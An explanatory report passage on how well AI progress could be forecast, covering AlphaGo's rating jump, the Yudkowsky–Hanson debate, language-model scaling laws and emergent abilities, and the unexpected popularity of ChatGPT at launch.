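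The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui had a rating of 3,140, 1,211 points more than Crazy Stone. By AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity, this jump equals about five years of progress at Zen's rate, or ten and a half years at half that rate. It would count as substantial only on the slowest trend in the table, but it was clearly larger than any jump in the chess records.

### Counting the machines and the people

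Brundage thought that even this comparison made AlphaGo look more impressive than it was. Most Go programs were made by one or two people or a small university group, and he could find none that used more than about 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 and far more hardware. In his view, comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone means comparing the best program a small team can make on a small computer with the best a rich company can make on a very large one.

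His main evidence is DeepMind's own hardware study. DeepMind ran AlphaGo with different numbers of CPUs and graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 809 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 1,239 |

The ratings span 987 points, from amateur to professional strength, with no change in the algorithm. Brundage pointed out that the smallest version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and might not have beaten the newest version of Zen.

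The study supports him less than it first seems to. More than half of the range comes from adding the second GPU, probably because 40 parallel searches were waiting for the single GPU in the smallest version. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone, equal to three and a half years of progress at Zen's rate. The remaining hardware added another 430 points. The comparison is rough, since AlphaGo had two seconds a move in the hardware study and Crazy Stone had five in the main tournament. It also leaves out training, for which DeepMind used 50 GPUs for about four weeks, and nobody knows how strong Crazy Stone would have been with similar resources.

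Later evidence is mixed on how much the inputs mattered. Brundage suspected that AlphaGo depended on its large collection of human games, but DeepMind's next version did not use them. On hardware, *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reconstruction of a later DeepMind program, found that doubling the search during play still added about 200 rating points to its final model. The older Go programs Grace studied had gained about 100 points per doubling, and less as they grew stronger.

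Brundage concluded that it "isn't obvious" that AlphaGo departed from a properly adjusted trend. That seems right as an explanation of what happened, but it is less helpful to someone forecasting in 2014, who would have had to predict that Google would buy DeepMind that year and let it spend so much on a board game. IBM's budget determined when the chess match took place, but Google's budget also changed how fast Go programs improved.

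### Yudkowsky and Hanson on uneven progress

AlphaGo also became part of an older dispute about whether AI advances in large jumps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had debated since 2008 whether a single AI system might "foom", meaning improve so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements spread over many organisations, while Yudkowsky thought a few insights about the basic design could produce very large gains in one place.

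In October 2017 DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, learned only from games against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Its rating was 5,185, over 1,500 points above the best human players, as *Truth from Zero* (2017) notes. AlphaGo had therefore gained about 2,000 points in the two years since the Fan Hui match, which would have taken nearly nine years at Zen's old rate. Ratings from games between versions of one program tend to overstate such gains, but progress was still much faster than its old pace.

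Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program was simpler than AlphaGo and played better without using the centuries of human knowledge of Go. It reached superhuman strength after three days of self-play. One laboratory had built it with little help from the wider economy, and without any AI improving its own design. He admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

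He also answered people who pointed out that AlphaGo's techniques were mostly old. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as saying that its precursors were incremental as technology but "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". A program with nineteen of the twenty necessary ideas need not play 95% as well as one with all twenty. DeepMind's tests fit this fairly well, since parts that left AlphaGo weaker than Crazy Stone when used alone made it far stronger when combined.

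Hanson replied that one large gain should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large gains occur, just as one big earthquake should hardly change estimates of how often big earthquakes occur. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small advances. If AI research came in bigger lumps than other research, Hanson argued, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations, but the distribution of citations is very similar across scientific fields. He also thought Go was too narrow to settle the question. Computers have long had simple tools, such as sorting and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another of these. He expected a system able to do most jobs in the economy to need a complicated mixture of many tools.

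Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky was right that a capability trend can break without warning to outsiders, because this one did. Hanson's caution about how often that happens is also justified. People discussed Go because of the jump, and AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero hardly count as two independent cases, since they came from one team working on one game. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance could change his mind.

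It is also unclear how sudden the jump looked from inside DeepMind. The team had been working on Go since at least 2014 and could test each new version against the last. Outsiders knew of programs that played at a strong amateur level, and then learned in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten a professional three months earlier.

### The match in Seoul and its audience

After the Fan Hui result became public, forecasters had to predict a match only six weeks away, and most still got it wrong. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had analysed the Deep Blue match, expected Lee to win. Lee himself predicted that he would win by a landslide. Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were equal. Brundage extended the hardware study's curve from two seconds a move to about five minutes and got roughly Lee's rating. He noted that DeepMind was also improving the program,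 and gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning.

The pessimists based their view on the October 2015 games, in which experts had found real mistakes. AlphaGo needed about 360 more points to match Lee, which would have taken a year and a half at Zen's rate of improvement. DeepMind's programs gained an average of about 1,000 points a year between the Fan Hui match and AlphaGo Zero, fast enough to close the gap in five months.

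AlphaGo won the first three games and therefore the match. Lee won the fourth with a move in the centre that other professionals had not foreseen, and AlphaGo won the fifth. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates superhuman play a little later, to 2017, when an improved AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May. By her count, programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to champion. The last stretch, from AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui to its win over Ke Jie, took nineteen months.

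The public reaction was largest where Go is popular. About 60 million people in China watched the first game online. In South Korea, where Lee was a national hero, the government announced on 17 March, two days after the last game, that it would invest 1 trillion won (about $860 million) in AI over five years. Part of the plan probably existed already, but the match evidently influenced the timing of the announcement and how much attention it got.

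The effect on Chinese policy is harder to establish, but AlphaGo probably made an existing policy more urgent. There is little evidence that it started the policy. In July 2017, two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that Lee Sedol's loss had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo's wins the country's "Sputnik moment". But the State Council had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, before any of those wins. The White House had also published a national research strategy for AI in October 2016, which gave Chinese planners another reason to act. Nor did the government use the Ke Jie match to rally the public,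 since the authorities stopped Chinese sites from showing it live.

Western interest was much smaller. The main English-language broadcast of the Lee match averaged about 80,000 viewers and peaked at about 100,000 near the end of the first game. These figures count people watching at once, while the Chinese figure counts everyone reached, so the true gap is smaller than it looks, though still very wide. Few people in Europe or America play Go, and many would not have known who Lee was. Deep Blue departed less from its trend, but *Newsweek* put its rematch with Kasparov, whom many Western readers had heard of, on the cover before anyone knew the result.

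## Language models, 2018 to 2022: predictable loss and unpredictable skills

A chess or Go program plays one game, and a rating measures how well it plays. A language model can answer questions, translate, add numbers and write programs, although its developers train it mainly to predict text. Between 2018 and 2022 researchers learned to forecast, before training a model, how well it would predict text, but they found it much harder to forecast which tasks it could do.

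### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers inside its neural network, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. If "She poured the tea into the" is followed by "cup", a model that gave "cup" a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 5% has a loss of 3.0. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text. Like the Brier score, loss rewards honest probabilities, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

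OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018 with 117 million parameters, and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion. Developers could usually afford to train a model of GPT-3's size only once, so they had a strong reason to predict the result.

### Two scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its data and its *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and plotted their losses. On logarithmic scales the points fell on straight lines. For a model with *N* parameters and plenty of text to learn from, the line is

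$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The arrangement of the parameters hardly mattered. Two networks of the same size could have nearly the same loss even if one's ratio of width to depth was forty times the other's.

The line for compute has an exponent of 0.050, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Progress was slow but very regular, and some of the lines held over a ten-millionfold range. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the lines must flatten eventually, since the loss cannot fall to zero.

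At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows.

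The formula can be applied to two DeepMind models that used roughly the same compute, Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on almost five times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total with the 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

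By this estimate, Gopher's shortage of text raised its loss about five times as much as its limited size did. Hoffmann and colleagues had used their fits to predict that a smaller model with more text would do better, and they trained Chinchilla to test this. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and disputed the confidence intervals DeepMind had published.

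Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. The earlier team had mostly used very small models and had not adjusted the training schedule to the amount of text, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be. The developers of GPT-3, Gopher and several other large models therefore made their models too large for the compute they used. Kaplan and colleagues correctly predicted that loss would keep falling, but their recommended balance of model size and text was not an efficient way to lower it.

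### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test of a scaling law on a model that was still in training. OpenAI fitted the curve *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *L* is loss and *C* is compute, to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run. The curve very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of computer code.

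OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems used to compare models. It left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve such problems too rarely for researchers to measure a success rate. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered the forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. They were accurate or nearly accurate for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

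The report gives GPT-4's results on dozens of human exams, but no advance forecast for any of them. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 had scored 213 out of 400, in the bottom 10% of test-takers, and GPT-4 scored 298, in the top 10%. The change in rank looks larger than the change in points because most human candidates score between those two figures.

Some skills had even seemed to get worse as models grew. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extrapolated the earlier scores would have expected GPT-4 to do badly.

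People outside OpenAI could not have made the successful forecasts either. The company kept GPT-4's size, compute and training method secret, so an outsider who knew the right formula had no numbers to put into it.

### Skills that appeared suddenly

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, had described this mixture a year earlier in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Several of them had worked on the 2020 scaling laws. They argued that a model's overall performance is highly predictable but its specific skills are not. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the temperature on a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly.

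Three-digit addition is one example of a skill that was hard to predict. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Someone who had tested only the smaller versions would have had little reason to expect the largest could add.

Their second case was MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects such as law, history and mathematics. Guessing scores 25%. Versions of Gopher with under 6 billion parameters stayed below 30%, but the full 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write programs, the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% when the model's size doubled, although the previous hundredfold increase in size had brought very small gains.

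Ganguli and colleagues thought that predictable loss encourages investment, because a company can justify spending a large sum on a model if it knows the model will be better overall. But no one knows exactly which skills the model will have, and these could include harmful ones that smaller models lack.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The score on such a task stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above that level.

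Knowing the scale at which models gained one skill was little help in predicting the scale needed for another. Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, required over a hundred times as much compute as three-digit addition. The required size also varied between model families on the same benchmark. In the GPT-3 family, models first did well on MMLU at 175 billion parameters, but Chinchilla did so with 70 billion.

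Experts could also be wrong about why a model failed. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context when given only one example. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested trying a different kind. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with essentially the same design and about eight times as much compute. Robert Hyatt had made a similar mistake about chess programs and passed pawns.

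### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. (This is Rylan Schaeffer, not the Jonathan Schaeffer who analysed Deep Blue.) Suppose a task needs *L* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the answer earns nothing unless every token is correct. If errors are independent, the score is

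$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

A sum with a ten-digit answer shows the effect, if each digit counts as one token.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 is the largest improvement in the table, but it adds only 11 points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55. A researcher who records only whole answers therefore sees almost no progress for a long time and then sudden success.

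Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the corrections each answer needed, instead of marking it right or wrong, the same outputs showed steady improvement as the models got larger. They also asked many more questions, because a test with 100 questions can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries from one that never does. With the larger test, they found that even the small models got some answers entirely right.

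"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had produced many of the claims of emergent abilities, or sudden jumps in skill. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two scores, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps the researchers examined disappeared when they switched from one of these scores to the Brier score. The researchers also created a jump where nobody had reported one. Small image networks improved smoothly at reproducing pictures, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the score counted only pictures with an error below a chosen limit.

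Scoring explains only part of the jump in three-digit addition. If the answer has three digits, whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to roughly 22%, 43% and 93% per digit, which is smoother but still a large rise at the end. The gap in model sizes explains another part. The last two models differ thirteenfold in size, and OpenAI had built no version in between, so a steep but continuous curve could look like a jump.

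### What the reply leaves standing

Users often need the whole answer to be right. Someone adding up an invoice can't use a total with one wrong digit out of ten, and a program with one wrong line may not run. For these users the jump is real, even though the underlying skill grew steadily. In the terms used for chess, the per-digit score is a capability trend, and a usable answer is closer to a threshold milestone.

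The reply makes that milestone easier to forecast for anyone who can measure the underlying trend. Suppose the error rate per digit starts at 40% and halves every year. The share of fully correct ten-digit answers then rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35% and 60%. A forecaster who saw only the 0.6% would have almost nothing to extrapolate, but one who knew the per-digit trend could calculate the rest. Taking the logarithm of the share of correct answers has a similar effect, because the logarithm of *p*^10 is ten times the logarithm of *p*, where *p* is the accuracy per digit. This probably helps explain why OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval worked.

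For many useful tasks, though, such as writing an essay or a legal argument, nobody knows what to count in place of the digits in a sum. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models gave more probability to the right answer as model size increased, while their scores stayed flat. But this did not let the researchers predict the size at which scores would rise. Some of the jumps were also on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and there are no steps to give partial credit for.

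Later work supports their caution. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during training. Performance began to rise only after the loss had fallen below a certain level, even when the researchers measured it by the Brier score or the probability of the correct option. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks on which performance still jumps under a different metric, including a form of arithmetic and translation from French. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside the network during single training runs.

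Schaeffer and colleagues wrote only that some of the reported abilities appeared to be mirages, and they could not test Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM because the developers kept those models private. Scoring methods and sparse testing probably explain many of the famous graphs of sudden jumps in ability, but a forecaster can't assume that every skill would show smooth improvement if it were measured better.

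*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. A forecaster needs to know how the model will spread its probability over the wrong options, as well as how much it will give the right one. For example, a model that gives the correct option a 30% chance will choose correctly if the other three have about 23% each, but wrongly if one of them has 40%.

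### Predicting scores from weaker models

If smooth curves look like jumps because too few models were tested, testing more models should make the curves clearer. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark scores for 77 existing public models from 21 families. They found that three factors explained about 97% of the variation in scores. The largest factor, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% on its own.

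Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these factors to the score on a new task. They used weaker models to fit the curve and predicted the results of stronger ones on four tasks from Wei's collection, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For unscrambling words, they used 47 weaker models to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were good even when the weaker models did only slightly better than guessing. They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, and the predictions were again good.

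This is strong evidence that many emergent abilities follow a regular curve, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast them years ahead. The method predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on other tasks, so it requires either an existing model or a separate forecast of the next model's general ability. Predictions based on training compute instead of other scores were much worse, probably because some developers get better models from the same amount of compute.

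Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, were more pessimistic. They reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that, as loss fell, scores followed a simple curve on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose and fell again, or were too noisy to show a trend. The pattern could also depend on details of the test. Scores on a set of common-sense questions improved smoothly in one study but went up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

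Forecasters with a usable trend can now realistically aim for an error of a few percentage points. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the past progress of public models and used it to extend the progress curves of other models. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for ordinary S-shaped curves.

Tasks on which small models score nearly zero are much harder, because many different curves pass through a row of zeros. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by making the test easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the amount of help. A student who can't start a problem may still be able to finish it, and a better student will need to see less of the solution. In its simplest form, their formula is

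$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where *C* is the logarithm of compute, *H* is the amount of help and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More help raises the score in much the same way as more compute. The researchers can therefore fit the curve to small models that have help, and then set *H* to zero to predict how a large model will do alone.

In one test, researchers used models trained with up to 10^20 arithmetic operations to predict how a model trained with a thousand times as many would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The large model scored 25.9%, within 3 points of the forecast. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the large model's compute reduced that error by only a point. Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks,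 the forecasting method reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

These are the best results so far on the problem that Ganguli and colleagues described, but the researchers already had the large models' scores when they designed the method, so it has not yet been tested with registered forecasts like OpenAI's. The largest model in the GSM8K test used only about a third of GPT-3's compute. Each benchmark also needs worked solutions, which are easier to get for school mathematics than for an open research problem.

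Forecasts of loss also depend on careful experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that very small models, with as few as 4 million parameters, follow scaling laws if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. The team saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to find an accurate one. Small errors still grew when they extended the curve to larger models, so they recommend using small experiments more to compare designs than to predict exact losses.

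Most of these methods also work best when a developer trains every model the same way. But companies change their data and methods from one model to the next, and train each model further after it has learned to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can bring out abilities the model already had, so that models with similar compute end up with very different scores.

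Forecasters also need test scores to extrapolate from, and people sometimes discover a skill before anyone has written a test for it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 to tell stories. Players found that they could get it to talk about any subject with the right messages, which gave them general access to GPT-3.

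## The release of ChatGPT, November 2022: a small technical step with a large public effect

OpenAI released ChatGPT online for free on 30 November 2022, and over a million people signed up within five days. The response surprised even the people who had built it. Players of *AI Dungeon* could talk to GPT-3 about almost anything in 2020, but few other people had talked to a large language model before ChatGPT. On standard tests, ChatGPT was hardly better than models that OpenAI had been selling for most of the year.

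### Teaching a language model to answer

GPT-3 continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Someone who typed "What can I cook with leftover rice?" might get a recipe, but might also get more cooking questions, because web pages often list questions together.

OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The company had already used it for InstructGPT, a model it released in January 2022. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT and described the training in three steps. First, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, trainers ranked several answers to the same message, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score *r* that agreed with the rankings.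 In the method used for InstructGPT, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The reward model uses the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers in place of chess players. If one answer scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. In the last step, the chatbot wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

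The method rewards answers that people like, which are not necessarily true. OpenAI warned at the launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers. ChatGPT also tended to be long-winded, partly because the trainers had preferred longer answers.

Most of the technology behind ChatGPT predated its release. Its underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, an update of GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in *MIT Technology Review*. Jan Leike said that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year, and John Schulman said that ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks didn't differ much from those of the earlier models. The main change was the added conversational training data, which Liam Fedus said had turned out to help a lot. The discontinuity on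 those benchmarks was therefore close to zero, compared with five to ten years for AlphaGo.

But human feedback had improved much that the benchmarks did not measure, so a model with slightly better test scores could be far more useful for everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe. In OpenAI's comparisons in early 2022, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many.

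### A product that OpenAI nearly shelved

OpenAI began building the chatbot in early 2022 as a way to improve its language models, since a conversation gives constant feedback on whether the program has done what the user wanted. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that the first tests were disappointing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the testers didn't know what to talk to it about. The company switched to building expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data to train them.

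Schulman and Fedus remembered the tests more favorably. Schulman told Heaven that testers had a good impression of the product, and Fedus said the private trial had given the team some confidence. The accounts may describe different groups of testers, or people may have liked the chatbot once they thought of something to ask.

*Forbes* reported in February 2023 (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025) that OpenAI had decided in the autumn to shelve the chatbot. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman said. OpenAI reversed the decision in November, after the expert versions had failed to catch on with its own staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had become popular. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also hoped to get ahead of a competitor, according to an anniversary article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*.

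Inside the company, the launch was a "low-key research preview", and many employees didn't notice it. One employee told Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* that some of those who did know had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to the passage quoted in Willison (2023). Tech Policy Press notes that Hao and Warzel interviewed ten current and former employees, though the betting pool story came from only one of them. In January, Altman gave a similar estimate of how far expectations had fallen short, saying that he would have expected "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything".

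These people knew the model's scores, and some had used it for months. OpenAI was also good at forecasting a model's loss. But none of this helped them predict, even to within a factor of ten, how many people would want to try the chatbot.

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, suggested to Heaven that the staff spent so much time with the models that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. Leike said three months after the launch that the team still didn't know why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

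### Similar systems that did not have this effect

Several other companies had built chatbots by then, and OpenAI had been offering language models to developers since 2020.

| System | Released or announced | Who could use it | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | Developers on a waiting list until November 2021, then the public in most countries, for a fee after a free trial | Continued the user's text |
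| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | Google staff, then a small public test from August 2022 | Chatted |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | Adults in the United States, free | Chatted |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | September 2022 | Nobody outside DeepMind's own studies | Chatted |
| Galactica (Meta) | 15 November 2022 | Anyone, free, for three days | Wrote scientific text |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 28 November 2022 | The public in most countries, for a fee after a free trial | Followed written instructions |
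| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | The public in most countries, free | Chatted |

The model most similar to ChatGPT was text-davinci-003, released two days earlier. Like ChatGPT, it belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and, as VentureBeat reported, was trained with human feedback. Its abilities were therefore nearly the same, but it interested mainly programmers. Price explains only part of the difference, because new accounts came with $18 of free credit, enough for several hundred thousand words at two cents per 750 or so. Users also had to find a web page made for developers, with a large blank box and a column of technical settings, while ChatGPT looked like a messaging app, which people already knew how to use.

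Unlike text-davinci-003, BlenderBot 3 was a free chatbot on an ordinary web page. It was also as large as GPT-3 and could search the internet. But many of its answers were odd or irrelevant, and within days reporters had got it to repeat conspiracy theories about the 2020 election. Meta offered it only in the United States, which limited its audience, but that country is large enough for a chatbot to become very popular. The comparison suggests that a free, simple chatbot would not have attracted millions of people if its answers had been poor.

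Galactica is a harder case, because ChatGPT shared its worst fault. Meta had trained Galactica on millions of scientific papers and presented it as a tool for researchers, who soon found that it invented references and wrote fluent nonsense. Meta took the demonstration down after three days. ChatGPT, released two weeks later, also invented references. Galactica had no comparable training on human feedback, so the quality of the answers explains part of the difference in reception. The way the companies presented the two systems probably explains another part. An invented reference is a serious failure in a tool for scientists. OpenAI called its chatbot a preview and listed its faults, and in the first day people asked it for a cookie recipe and a *Seinfeld* script, where a mistake does little harm.

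LaMDA and Sparrow were probably the nearest rivals in ability, but almost nobody could try them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time that DeepMind had decided not to release Sparrow for security reasons, and that Google was still offering LaMDA only in a test environment. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had said that he believed LaMDA was sentient, and newspapers around the world covered the claim. But readers couldn't talk to LaMDA themselves, and the story faded within weeks.

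A chat program built on GPT-3 itself also existed in 2020. Mayne's *Why I Didn't Launch AI Channels* describes an app with separate conversations for games, web searches, work and ordinary chat. OpenAI's staff liked it and chose it as a showcase for GPT-3's launch, but Mayne never released it, and calls it wildly ambitious for the models of the time. Nobody knows whether the public would have liked it. Its model had not been trained with human feedback, so it would have needed more careful handling than ChatGPT did.

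Because any two of these systems differ in more than one respect, comparing them can't show exactly how much each cause mattered. The comparisons do suggest that good answers were necessary and that several companies could produce them by the autumn of 2022, but only OpenAI was also willing to offer them for free.

Offering ChatGPT for free was expensive. Altman said that each conversation cost OpenAI a few cents in computing. An outside estimate put the number of visitors at 13 million a day in January 2023. If each visitor had one two-cent conversation, the computing would cost about $8 million a month. Kahn reports that OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million for all of 2022. Like Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the release depended on a company's willingness to spend money on something that would not pay for itself directly.

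### How fast ChatGPT grew

OpenAI's leaders, who had an obvious interest in the figure, first reported in tweets that ChatGPT had reached one million users in five days. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers, supports this with company records, which show more than one million registered users by 5 December 2022.

The better-known figure of 100 million users in two months is less certain. Analysts at the bank UBS based it on web traffic estimates from the firm Similarweb, and reports of their note differ. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, Reuters) gives 100 million monthly users for January, while *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives 123 million. *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* (Engadget) adds that UBS estimated 57 million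 users for the first month.

Counts of website visitors can include the same person twice, once on a phone and once on a laptop. Chatterji and colleagues report over 100 million weekly logged-in users, but only a full year after launch. This measure is stricter, so it doesn't contradict the January estimate. The safest estimate is that tens of millions of people, and perhaps 100 million, had tried ChatGPT by the end of January. Most did not use it often. If 100 million visitors a month produced 13 million a day, the average visitor came on about four days in the month.

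Many news outlets also reported that ChatGPT had grown faster than any app in history, which is false. The UBS analysts had written only that they could not recall a faster rise in 20 years of following the internet. The second part of AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* found that the game Pokémon GO had grown substantially faster in 2016. ChatGPT's growth was still unusual, especially since Pokémon GO had months of publicity before its launch, whereas AI Impacts found no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch.

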